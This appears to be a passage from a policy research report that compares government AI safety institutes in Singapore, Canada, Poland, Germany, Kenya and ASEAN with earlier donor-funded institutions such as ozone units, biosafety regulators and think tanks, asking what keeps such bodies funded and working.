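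Linos and Pegram (2016) studied how the wording of the principles affected what governments built. They recorded 22 safeguards for institutions in 107 countries and compared them with the text. Where the principles set a firm requirement, both democracies and authoritarian states followed it closely. Where the wording was flexible, authoritarian states did less or ignored the task, with much the same result as if the principles had left it out.

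The AI network's Seoul statement was worded flexibly almost throughout. Diplomats use such wording because it helps to get everyone to sign, but the human rights record suggests that, for authoritarian states, a vague promise is no better than none. It also suggests that a firm requirement can work without a treaty. The network could, for example, require each member to publish at least one evaluation a year.

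*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) used statistics and case studies and found that formal safeguards contributed greatly to the institutions' effectiveness, even in authoritarian and transitional regimes. Political will could explain both the safeguards and the effectiveness, since a government that wants an effective institution will also write better rules for it. The authoritarian cases make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because authoritarian governments also differ in how much they want such an institution to work.

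Institutions with a mandate to handle complaints did particularly well, because the work helped them build a broad base of support. In Peru the ombudsman's caseload grew from 16,478 in 1997 to 130,616 in 2016. The Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* credits this growth to the office's success in resolving complaints and in using them to spot wider violations. Caseload is a better measure of how many people want help than of how many get it, and the Universal Rights Group cautions that the finding about complaints is not straightforward. But an office with 130,000 complainants a year would be hard to close without the public noticing.

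Anti-corruption commissions also receive complaints, so complaints alone can't explain why human rights institutions have a better record. One possible reason is that an ombudsman can satisfy many people by settling minor grievances, while the public tends to judge an anti-corruption commission by whether it convicts powerful people.

The public doesn't bring complaints to AI safety institutes, since few citizens know or care whether anyone has tested a model for its knowledge of chemical weapons. An institute could change this by taking complaints about the AI systems that banks, hospitals and welfare offices use. That would partly answer the criticism that these institutes ignore the AI already in use in poorer countries, but it would also pull staff away from studying the most advanced models.

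### Research institutes after ten years of core funding

The Think Tank Initiative came closest to a planned test of what happens when a long-term funder leaves. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) managed the programme, which supported policy research institutes in Africa, Asia and Latin America from 2008 to 2019. Christoplos, Pain and colleagues (2019), in *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI) Phase Two, 2014-2019*, count 43 institutes in 20 countries and a total budget of well over 200 million Canadian dollars. Most of the support was core funding, which the institutes could spend on whatever they needed, including salaries and buildings. The grants were meant to cover 20% to 30% of an institute's operating expenses, according to On Think Tanks' *The external evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative* (2013).

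The evaluators interviewed the directors of all 43 institutes and followed 13 of them through three rounds of interviews over three years. The programme's records didn't contain enough data for a numerical baseline, so the evaluators relied mostly on what people told them.

While the money lasted, institutes hired better researchers, set their own agendas and improved their standing with policymakers. The evaluators thought core funding had helped them more than any of the training. Their finances improved much less. Over the decade, IDRC's risk rating improved by a level for four institutes, worsened for four and ended where it started for the other 35.

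Christoplos and colleagues argue that staying at the same level could be seen as a success, because other donors were cutting back over the same years. This is reasonable, but the ratings don't show that the type of funding was changing. Total income mostly held up, while short projects that didn't cover the cost of running an institute were replacing flexible grants. Some institutes had already gone back to consultancy work and had fewer permanent senior staff. Resource dependence theory predicts this shift towards work for paying clients.

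The institutes with the best prospects had usually been secure before the programme began, often because they had an endowment. The Institute of Policy Studies of Sri Lanka was able to leave its endowment untouched for ten years and can now pay all its core running costs from it. Most institutes that tried to start an endowment in the last five years of the programme were too late to build one that could support them.

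The funders had no real plan for what would happen when their funding ended. When the programme started, they hoped that other donors would take over, since donor governments had recently promised more predictable, long-term aid, but those commitments faded. The institutes knew from the start that the money would stop after ten years, but some directors said that a warning was not much help by itself. A scheme to develop better business models changed how participating institutes thought about raising money, but the evaluators couldn't trace any new income to it.

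Many institutes in Latin America and South Asia avoided government funding, an obvious alternative to foreign money, because it would bring them "too close for comfort" to the people they were supposed to scrutinise. A research group may therefore be right to refuse a core budget from the national treasury, which complicates the idea of domestic ownership.

The evaluation came out in April 2019, the year the programme ended, so its judgements about whether the institutes would survive are forecasts. But it shows that ten years of renewed funding can improve an institute's work without giving it a secure income afterwards. No treaty required anyone to buy the institutes' research, and few institutes had a routine task that a government couldn't do without.

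### How far the comparison holds

The earlier institutions differ in all four features that might explain what happened to them, and AI safety offices have fewer of those features than the ozone units did.

| | Foreign money after the start | International duty | Support at home | Recurring task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone units under the Multilateral Fund | Renewed since 1992 | Binding, with dates | Limited | Yearly reports and import controls |
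| Ozone units in non-EU transition countries | Interrupted for years | Binding, with dates | Limited | Yearly reports and import controls |
| Biosafety regulators | Continued for some | Binding | Limited | Only when somebody applies |
| Anti-corruption commissions | Varied | None when most began | Wide but weak | Open-ended |
| Human rights institutions | No common fund | Non-binding principles | Strong where they handle complaints | Complaints |
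| Research institutes | Ten years, then none | None | Varied | None |
| AI safety offices in smaller states | Mostly unknown | Non-binding statements | Little so far | None required |

Some of these entries are rough judgements, and a handful of cases can't separate four causes. The two rows on ozone are the most informative because they are alike in so many other ways. They suggest that a duty and a deadline do not keep an office open if nobody pays for it. The research institutes suggest that money alone keeps an institution open only while the money lasts.

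AI testing is also harder than all this older work, first because it costs more. The $44.9 million planned for ozone units in 2027–2029 is about $104,000 a year for each of the 144 countries the fund has supported. CSIS gave a figure of about $10 million a year for AI safety institutes outside Britain, which would pay for nearly a hundred ozone units. An office with an ozone unit's budget could employ one or two people to attend network meetings and pass on warnings. It couldn't employ a team to test advanced models, because the people who can do that are scarce and AI companies pay them very well. Christoplos and colleagues found that an institute's future depended above all on keeping its best researchers, and those were economists and policy analysts, who are much easier to replace than people who can test advanced models.

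Access is also harder for an AI safety institute. The older offices had some power over the companies they dealt with, even in poor countries, and this gave the companies a reason to cooperate. A customs officer can stop a cylinder of banned refrigerant at the border, and a biosafety regulator can refuse to consider a seed company's application until the company sends its safety data. An AI safety institute has no such power over a foreign developer, and the country's citizens can often use a new model online whether or not the institute approves.

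AI tests also go out of date quickly. The Montreal Protocol's members have changed their list of chemicals and their timetable several times since 1987, but countries usually get years to prepare. Even at that pace, Azerbaijan's unit had trouble tracking one more form of one chemical. An AI benchmark can become useless within months, and the AI network's first guide to testing did not cover the agents that some institutes were already evaluating. A three-year grant that lists its tests in advance would be paying for outdated tests by the end.

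Biosafety seems to be the older case closest to a government AI office. In both, a government has to judge the risks of a technology that mostly foreign companies develop, and few people in the country have the scientific skills to do it. Outsiders supply a template and tools, and an international body shares information. The biosafety record suggests that the template will spread much faster than the ability to use it.

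Comparing AI offices with biosafety regulators makes the offices look stronger than they are, because the regulators can refuse an application, a power AI offices lack. The comparison may also understate demand for the offices' work. A country may wait years for its first application to grow a genetically modified crop, but chatbots reached most countries without anyone applying for permission, and a government worried about AI-assisted attacks on its banks has a pressing reason to want advice.

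The Think Tank Initiative is a better guide to how university laboratories and independent research groups might fare, since they, like its institutes, depend on skilled people and foreign grants. But most of those institutes were already established when they joined. A new AI safety group with three staff starts from a weaker position, so it may do worse than the initiative's mixed results suggest.

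Because of these differences, the older failures are better evidence about AI offices than the older successes. If ozone units with cheap staff, stable methods and legal powers faded when their funding stopped, AI offices without those advantages will probably fade too. The survival of other ozone units is less reassuring, because a treaty and 34 years of grants supported them.

The one serious counterargument is that a country doesn't need to build a laboratory to test AI models. The main evaluation software is free, much of the work can be done on rented computers, and AI may soon do more of it. That could make an AI office cheaper to run than today's budgets suggest, and quicker to restart after a gap. The argument is plausible for tests of publicly available models, but none of this helps an institute get access to unreleased ones.

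### The failures that evaluators miss

The record of earlier institutions probably looks better than it should, because evaluators can visit a working office more easily than a closed one. *Tackling Corruption in Commonwealth Africa* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2023) covers Botswana, Lesotho, Mauritius, Rwanda and Seychelles, which were chosen because they scored relatively well on an international corruption index or had improved significantly. That is a sensible way to find good practice, but it can't show how often anti-corruption agencies succeed. The meeting in Accra had a similar problem, because an agency that had closed by 2014 had no director to send.

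The Think Tank Initiative selected its institutes twice. It first chose 52 from more than 600 applicants in 23 countries, according to its report on its first two years, and these were presumably among the stronger candidates. The institutes then had to reapply halfway through, and the final evaluation covered 43. The results therefore leave out at least nine of the original 52, and some of those may have been the ones that most needed the money. The number of institutes in the second phase is also uncertain, since IDRC counts 48.

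Offices that stay open can also lose evidence. When Smirnov visited the four ozone units about three years after their grant ended, some had lost important documents. Their staff blamed turnover and said nobody had told them to keep the files for an evaluation.

Many of the evaluators worked for the organisations they evaluated, or were hired by them. UNEP wrote the 2006 comparison of its own biosafety projects, and the GEF's evaluation office reviews work that the GEF paid for. Their findings still have some value, but this is a reason to give more weight to the unflattering ones. For example, the GEF evaluators had little to gain from reporting that some ozone units had stopped working.

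Their method is worth copying for the same reason. They started with a list of the 18 countries that had received money, then looked for what was left in each. They treated companies the same way and found that 54 of 71 were still in business in 2009 and 17 were not. An evaluator of AI safety offices could do this by listing every country that accepted an invitation or a grant in 2024, before any of the offices disappear.

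## Which governments paid for their own AI safety body

Several of the older institutions weakened when a foreign funder left. A government that pays for its own AI safety body avoids that risk. Singapore and Canada took the idea from abroad but funded it themselves, while Germany is starting with staff from its own agencies. These countries are a useful comparison for the bodies that outsiders started. If a self-funded institute is also slow to begin testing or has to ask foreign companies for access, foreign funding can't be the only cause of those problems.

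### Seven countries compared

| Country | Start | Host and legal basis | Who does the work | Money | Published work | Smaller state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | May 2024 | University centre, designated by a government agency | The centre's researchers and agency officials | S$50 million for the whole centre from 2022, from the state | Tests of AI agents, multilingual tests, testing software | Yes |
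| Canada | November 2024 | Office in the federal innovation department | Officials, government scientists, grant-funded academics | C$50 million in 2024 and again in 2026, from the state | Guidance on evaluation, joint study of AI graders | Borderline: G7 member, home of Cohere |
| Poland | December 2024 | NASK, a state research institute | NASK's former AI division | State research grant for one project; core budget — | — | Yes, though it votes on EU law |
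| South Korea | By January 2026 | — | — | — | Test of AI agents with Singapore | Borderline: strong domestic AI companies |
| Australia | Between late 2024 and July 2026 | — | — | — | — | Arguably |
| Germany | Decided June 2026 | National Security Council decision; permanent legal form open | Two existing federal agencies | Existing agency resources at first | — | No: large economy with weight in the EU |
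| India | Disputed | — | — | — | — | No: very large market |

A dash marks a detail left out of the comparison and doesn't mean that no record exists.

The table shows who does the work rather than how many people do it. The institutes in Singapore, Canada and Germany all borrow people from other bodies, so a headcount would depend on who was counted.

Only Singapore and Poland clearly fit the definition of a smaller state, and both have advantages most smaller states lack. Singapore is rich, and Poland has a say in the EU's AI rules. The comparison is therefore more useful for seeing what goes wrong even under good conditions than for seeing what a poorer country could achieve.

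Canada's institute is the easiest to follow from idea to budget. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, raised the possibility in an interview with The Logic, a Canadian news site, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million, and the institute opened that November. A Government of Canada *Question Period Note* describes a small structure in which an office in the innovation department handles policy and foreign relations, while researchers elsewhere do the science. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which already ran much of the national AI strategy, manages the grants for academics.

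When Canada's institute opened, officials had not decided which risks it would test for or whether it would ask to see models before release. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that, by the summer of 2026, Canada's National Research Council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Canada is rich, used its own money and has three well-known AI research institutes, yet it was still hiring for the new institute's central task more than eighteen months after the opening. That is a good reason not to judge a poorer country's office a failure for having few results in its first two years.

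Canada has also paid more than once. Its June 2026 AI strategy includes C$50 million for the institute (Swensrude 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). Schwab and colleagues describe the strategy as a commitment to expand the institute, so this is probably new money and not a second announcement of the first C$50 million. Canada had changed prime ministers in the meantime. A renewal under a new leader is better evidence of domestic support than the original grant, although the same party stayed in power.

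### Singapore started with a laboratory

Singapore had most of the parts of an AI safety institute before it set one up. In July 2021 two state bodies, the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the digital economy, pledged S$50 million over five years for research on "digital trust", according to The Edge Markets. In June 2022 the communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced that IMDA had chosen Nanyang Technological University to run a national centre (EDB, *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*). The new Digital Trust Centre worked on privacy, data sharing and digital identity, and AI safety was not its main purpose.

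IMDA was meanwhile developing AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing AI systems. In October 2023 it finished an item-by-item comparison of AI Verify with the American government's risk management framework. Singapore's government also mentioned a research partnership with the new British institute in an answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). By the end of 2023 Singapore also had a funded laboratory.

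On 22 May 2024, the day after governments signed the statement in Seoul, IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute, as NTU announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, and it shares the technical work with the institute, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*.

The money is entirely domestic, but it is hard to say how much of it goes to AI safety. The S$50 million (about US$37 million) covers everything the centre does, including digital identity and the training of 100 researchers. The Digital Trust Centre dates the grant from 1 October 2022. If it lasts the five years originally pledged, it will end in autumn 2027, which will be the first real test of whether the government wants to keep paying. The government could easily afford to. An MP's question to the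 digital ministry, MDDI (2026), refers to more than S$1 billion of state funding for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, and the centre's S$10 million a year would be around a twentieth of the yearly average.

Singapore's choice of tests is also at least partly its own. Its institute concentrates on whether AI systems behave safely in different languages and whether AI agents leak private information, rather than on cyberattacks or biological weapons. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety tests into other languages, and with Canada's to study whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. It also studies emotional dependence on chatbots.

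In January 2026 Singapore's AISI published *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which describes a test it carried out with South Korea's institute. The two institutes gave agents multi-step jobs that an office assistant or customer service agent might do, and checked both whether the agents finished the job and whether they exposed sensitive data. If the test had measured only leaks, an agent that refused every task would have looked safe.

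The institute also invited people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to make AI applications leak data, in English and in regional languages. The Singapore AISI (2026) reports that the applications' protections were inconsistent and their safeguards were inadequate across languages. Singapore adapted a foreign design to a problem its own multilingual population has, which is close to what the theory of legal transplants recommends. The exercise also partly addresses the complaint that such institutes ignore AI that people already use.

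Of the three criteria for taking root, Singapore does well on ownership. It also does well on the first half of function, because it runs and publishes tests and now leads some of the network's joint testing exercises. The second half is harder to establish. In its account of its work, the institute names no company that changed a product and no ministry that changed a decision because of a finding, though some may have done so privately. The institute also doesn't mention access to unreleased models, although the government promised in its 2023 national AI strategy to test frontier models itself.

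An outside funder could help another small country follow the same order as Singapore by supporting an existing laboratory before anyone creates an institute. But Singapore had already spent heavily on its universities, and few countries that depend on foreign aid have a comparable laboratory to rename as an institute.

### Germany decided late, and India's position is unclear

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but did not act on it until 8 June 2026, when its National Security Council decided to create an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a virtual institution for now. Its "nucleus" draws on two existing agencies, with the Federal Office for Information Security handling security and the Federal Network Agency handling safety. In early August a ministry spokesperson reportedly said that the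 nucleus was already working. The formal announcement followed on 31 August.

Germany took two years to decide and about two months to start. It already had people who could do the work, which suggests that a shortage of experts did not delay the decision. The debate about Claude Mythos and the financial system seems to have made the decision urgent. But researchers had published a proposal for an institute in October 2025, so supporters had a design ready when the politics changed.

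The institute's scope and location are still undecided. The council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while the later announcement describes a wider role that includes AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The digital industry association Bitkom wants the institute to study only the most serious threats from frontier models, whereas researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment and public services too. Wählisch reports that Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it.

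Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, partly because a company has more freedom over pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Independence from the two host agencies might also matter, because both are regulators and some interest groups argue that developers will share more with a body that can't punish them. This argument has some merit, but an institute without the power to punish would have no way to oblige a reluctant developer to cooperate.

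India is harder to classify because sources disagree about whether it has a safety institute. Schwab and colleagues list one among the bodies they found, as does Wählisch, but the headline of a Hindustan Times opinion piece published on 1 October 2026, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, implies that it doesn't exist yet. Both may be right, since Schwab and colleagues record bodies that official documents name, whether or not they have staff, while a commentator is more likely to ask whether anyone is testing models. An opinion piece can't establish that an institute has no staff, but the disagreement shows that a name in a policy document is weak evidence of a working institute.

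### What twenty governments have written down

The survey by Schwab and colleagues also covers governments that have no institute. The researchers chose jurisdictions from several regions, included both countries that shape international agreements and countries that mostly receive them, and looked for languages the team could read. They scored each jurisdiction on six equally weighted measures, including economic size, computing resources, diplomacy and participation in AI governance. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France without large gaps, so the sample covers a broad range, but the researchers caution that it isn't representative.

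Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills. They kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to its particular dangers. They coded each relevant provision under four headings: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For every provision they recorded who had to act, at what stage, and whether the duty was binding. AI tools helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

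A "confirmed absence" of rules means that a full search found none. Where a search could not be finished, the coverage is marked as uncertain. South Africa had no relevant provision, having withdrawn its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

Only 22% of the provisions the survey found are in binding law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on evaluating models, but only six of these 136 provisions are binding. Ninety allow or require an organisation to assess itself, and only 30 allow for an independent assessor. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure.

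Twenty-three of the evaluation provisions create capacity, such as institutes, toolkits and standards programmes, without requiring any test. This helps explain why AI safety institutes spread so fast. A government can announce one without fighting industry or passing a new law, and still have something to show at the next summit.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require AI providers to evaluate their systems. None has passed, and the survey found no evaluation institute in any of the four countries. Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and Japan have institutes but do not legally require developers to evaluate models. The EU has both an institute and a legal requirement. South Korea apparently does too, but the survey is a working paper and is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract lists only the EU as having such a requirement, while its detailed findings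 add a 2025 South Korean law.

An institute and a law would work better together. A law gives an evaluator a reason to expect answers from a developer, and an evaluator lets the government check whether the developer obeyed. A country with only one of them has to rely on goodwill or on the company's own account. But passing a law is hard for a small country that fears losing access to new products, and domestic support can be weak, as it was for the Chilean bill. Two experts in Chile expected the bill to go no further in its current form because companies, academics and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

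The survey measures written rules, which can understate or overstate what happens in practice. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a rule that looks voluntary may work like a law. The survey also records the powers a body holds on paper, not whether it has the staff, budget or skill to use them. Some of the eleven jurisdictions where the researchers identified an evaluation body may therefore not have had a working one. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's high score less surprising.

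### A regional network in Southeast Asia

A country that can't afford its own institute could share one with its neighbours. If the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) equally split the US$10 million a year that CSIS gave as a typical budget, each would pay less than US$1 million. They would also have a reason to share the work, since a test of a chatbot in Malay is useful in several of their countries.

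ASEAN leaders adopted a declaration establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia had made the network a priority of its year as chair, so the initiative came from inside the region. As of that December, the plan was to have a dedicated secretariat in Malaysia and a governing council of senior officials, and to open the headquarters in early 2026 (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025).

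Digital ministers endorsed the declaration at their meeting in Hanoi in January 2026. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, then confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, carried in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), described a platform for capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, but did not include a budget, number of staff or first project.

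This record covers the network's creation but not its work, so it is unknown whether the network now has staff, money and a programme. Political approval came quickly, as ministers endorsed the network less than three months after the leaders' declaration. But the theory of isomorphic mimicry and the history of biosafety frameworks both suggest that approval is the part of institution-building that tends to go smoothly. Better evidence would be a published budget with contributions from several members, or a test result that one of them used.

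The tasks the minister listed are those of a forum, and none requires a laboratory. That may be sensible, because Singapore already tests models in regional languages and runs workshops for its neighbours. Kuala Lumpur could bring governments together while Singapore supplied the technical work. The risk is that the other ten members would then depend on Singapore for methods and expertise. That would be cheaper than depending on Washington or London, but most of them would still have no one who can run a test.

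The region also has many forums for discussing AI policy. In 2025 and 2026 the OECD, with support from Japan and Britain, held AI policy workshops in Bangkok and a roundtable in Tokyo. Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) write in *From dialogue to delivery* that countries there wanted help with setting priorities and coordinating ministries. A new network would add little by offering more workshops on principles, but it could add a lot by maintaining a shared set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, because few companies have much commercial reason to do so thoroughly.

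### Poland's institute and OpenAI

Poland's NASK is a state research institute that also houses CERT Polska, a team that responds to cyberattacks. In December 2024 NASK turned its AI division into a research centre for the security and safe use of AI, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Like Singapore, Poland began with people who were already doing related work. At least some of the money is domestic. In August 2026 NASK (2026) announced a state research grant of 1,174,946 złoty, roughly US$300,000, for a project on how to evaluate AI safety reliably.

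On 23 October 2026 NASK and OpenAI announced an agreement to "explore collaboration" on safety, security and technical research, including ways of assessing advanced AI systems, finding weaknesses and strengthening safeguards. The agreement is still mostly an intention. As EconoTimes noted in *Poland's NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026), the announcement gave no budget, timetable, first project or testing method, and named no model for NASK to assess.

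An agreement with a developer is attractive to NASK because it could bring access to the developer's models, and Poland is not a member of the international network. NASK had already benefited from working with OpenAI. In July it joined a small group of organisations with access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a restricted model for security work, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA otworzyły Polsce dostęp do potężnej technologii AI* (2026). CERT Polska found six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik network routers through an OpenAI access programme. An attacker who combined two of them could take full control of some devices without a password. Many AI safety bodies cannot point to a public benefit this concrete.

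NASK and OpenAI both want to use OpenAI's models to find holes in routers, but their interests could diverge over flaws in the models themselves. If NASK found that a model was dangerous, or that its safeguards worked badly in Polish, it might want to publish before OpenAI had fixed the problem. Resource dependence theory predicts that NASK would hesitate, for fear of losing its access to the models.

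OpenAI also described the agreement as part of an effort to set shared international methods for measuring risks, reviewing safeguards and reporting incidents. Developers know their own systems better than anyone, so leaving them out would produce worse methods. But a company that helps decide what counts as a dangerous result gains some influence over whether its own models pass. OpenAI even refers to NASK's centre as Poland's AI Safety Institute, a title that a government would normally give.

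The British institute also relies on voluntary access, so it would be unfair to treat NASK as uniquely compromised. Singapore is moving in a similar direction. IMDA announced a partnership with Microsoft on frontier AI safety in June 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). The terms of access matter more. NASK would be much safer with a written right to publish after a fixed delay, and with similar agreements with other developers so that it could withstand losing one. Without either, NASK could still do good security research, but it would be in a weak position to judge OpenAI.

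### Why some governments moved faster

Singapore named an institute less than seven months after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Canada took a year to name one, and Poland took thirteen months. Germany took thirty-one months to decide on one.

A jurisdiction's wealth explains whether it has an institute better than how quickly it set one up. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, ten of the fourteen high-income jurisdictions have an evaluation body. The four without one are Israel, Taiwan, Chile and the United Arab Emirates. Of the other six jurisdictions, only India is counted as having one, and its existence is in doubt. Germany had far more money than Poland but took longer to set one up.

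Taking part in the summits looks like an even better predictor. All nine of the surveyed jurisdictions that signed the Seoul statement now have a body, as do two of the eleven that didn't sign (India and Switzerland). This doesn't show that signing causes governments to build institutes, because Britain, Japan and others had announced theirs before Seoul, and a government that already wants an institute is more likely to sign a statement about institutes. Germany's signature may have helped supporters of a German institute later, since Pralle and colleagues describe the 2026 decision as carrying out that commitment, but it clearly didn't make the government act quickly.

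An existing laboratory or agency made it easy to set up an AI safety body once a government had decided to. Singapore and Poland gave existing groups a new role, and the nucleus of Germany's body was running within about two months. But having such an organization doesn't explain when governments decide, because Germany's cybersecurity agency was just as available in 2024.

The number of people who had to agree may explain more. NASK reorganised one of its own divisions, and in Singapore one agency gave a new title to a centre it already funded. Canada needed a budget and a department to house its institute. Germany needed its National Security Council to agree, and it is still reconciling the interests of two agencies, several cities and an industry association. Being able to rely on the EU's AI Office in the meantime may also have made a German institute seem less urgent, although France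 had the same option and moved earlier.

An agency can create an institute quickly if it doesn't have to ask other ministries, but those ministries will then have made no promise to use the institute's findings. Germany's slow negotiations could eventually produce an institute with more influence than one set up quickly by a single agency, or a compromise that satisfies only the host city.

Only four countries have firm dates, and there are at least four plausible explanations for why some started faster than others, so several can fit equally well. The countries also watched one another at the same summits, so they are not four independent cases. The ranking depends on what counts as a start. Singapore's date is when an existing centre received a new title, while Germany's is when it decided to create something that still has no permanent form. Counting from the first published test of a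 frontier model might change the order. The idea that fewer approvals mean a faster start was drawn from these four countries, so it is expected to fit them. Australia and South Korea would be a fairer test.

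## Kenya's place in the international network

Kenya started with membership in the international network, and two years later it is still hard to tell whether it has an AI safety institute. By contrast, before they had institutes, Singapore had a laboratory and Canada had a budget. Kenya is also the network's only lower-middle-income member, so its experience is better evidence than theirs of what an outside invitation can start in a poorer country.

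### A seat before an institute

President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as Special Envoy on Technology in March 2024. The post was the first of its kind in Africa, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo*. The envoy's office belongs to both the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. The UN secretary-general had already appointed Thigo to a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Kenya also co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024.

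The American government listed Kenya as a network member that autumn, although Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Thigo represented Kenya at the launch in San Francisco. The Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* called the launch a historic step. It is unclear why the American government chose Kenya, but having a technology ambassador made the country easy to invite.

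The network accepted government-backed scientific offices as well as institutes. Thigo's office is part of the government, but most of its work is diplomacy. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes meetings about satellite data, ride-hailing, food exports, digital payments and French investment. Its one item devoted to AI safety is about a planned competition, the AI Safety Prize Challenge. It doesn't mention a Kenyan AI safety institute.

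Kenya is not on Australia's list of participants at the network's July 2025 meeting. Kenya was still one of the ten members when the network met in Seoul a year later, and its omission from the list doesn't show that it had lost interest or left.

### What "Kenya AISI" probably is

Researchers disagree about whether Kenya has an institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes the most specific claim that it does, saying that "Kenya AISI" has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, and lacks only dedicated computing power. The paper cites no source for the team or the mandate, and there seems to be no public founding document, budget line, staff list or website to check the claim against.

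Kenya's participant may be called an AI safety institute because the network uses that name as shorthand. Kenya took part in two joint testing exercises in 2025, writing fraud tasks and assessing answers in Kiswahili, though no record shows it running the models. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the participants as "AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) and government mandated offices", then mostly calls all of them "AISIs". *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) opens with almost the same description. Neither report makes clear whether Kenya's participant was an institute or an office.

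The two reports' lists of contributors are more helpful. They don't give employers, but the names appear to be grouped by country, and the same four seemingly Kenyan contributors appear in both. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which gives Kasaon's affiliation as the AI Action Lab. An "Action Lab" also appears throughout the envoy's newsletter, which describes it doing much of the office's technical work. In January 2026 it helped cut a list of 40 possible government AI projects to 17, supported the drafting of a national AI policy and looked for partners for the safety prize.

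"Kenya AISI" is therefore most likely a name for a few people in or around the envoy's Action Lab. This is an inference from one person's affiliation, and the other three contributors may work elsewhere.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is further evidence against a separate institute. Published in August 2025, after both exercises, it stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kasaon, Adan and Wiaterek were all among its 25 authors, though a co-author may not have checked every sentence. Kenya could have set up an institute quietly after August, but that would not explain why Adan and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the August paper, use the name for the team that took part in the earlier 2025 tests.

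They may still know something that nobody has published. They checked their reading of the documents informally with people from several of the projects they studied. Adan and Wiaterek also belong to the Centre for AI Security and Access, which discussed the safety prize with the Action Lab in January 2026. These contacts make the claim about a permanent team more credible, but the claim could also have come from the team itself. The same four names appear in February and July 2025, which suggests some continuity, but five months is too short to distinguish permanent staff from people on a project. The team's legal status, budget and size are unknown.

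### The AI strategy and its foreign partners

The Kenyan government launched its national AI strategy on 27 March 2025, four months after joining the network. The strategy does not commit the government to creating an institute. According to CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, written at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the government plans to develop local safety standards, apply them through assessments and audits, and "potentially develop a national AI risk and safety institute".

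Foreign governments supported the strategy. The acknowledgements in the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) thank four of them:

- Germany's development ministry and the European Union, which worked through a digital centre in Kenya run by the German aid agency GIZ
- Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also managed the Think Tank Initiative
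- Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international group, led the town halls, focus groups and interviews. The acknowledgements don't list what each partner paid or who drafted which part.

Kenyans had a large part in the process too. The ministry began with three workshops for people working on AI, who voted for a smaller working group to represent them. That group met four times in person and twice online. The ministry then presented the strategy at two more workshops, where participants largely agreed with it.

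The contents also seem to reflect Kenyan priorities more than the list of partners might suggest. The government wants Kenya to build its own AI models, keep more control of its data and avoid depending on foreign systems that don't fit local needs. If any of the foreign partners were pushing for a safety institute, they had little success. Their involvement is a reason to ask who sets the agenda, but it isn't evidence that foreigners do. Foreign support is also a normal part of Kenyan research. *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) includes "development partners" in the national science system, alongside state agencies, universities and companies.

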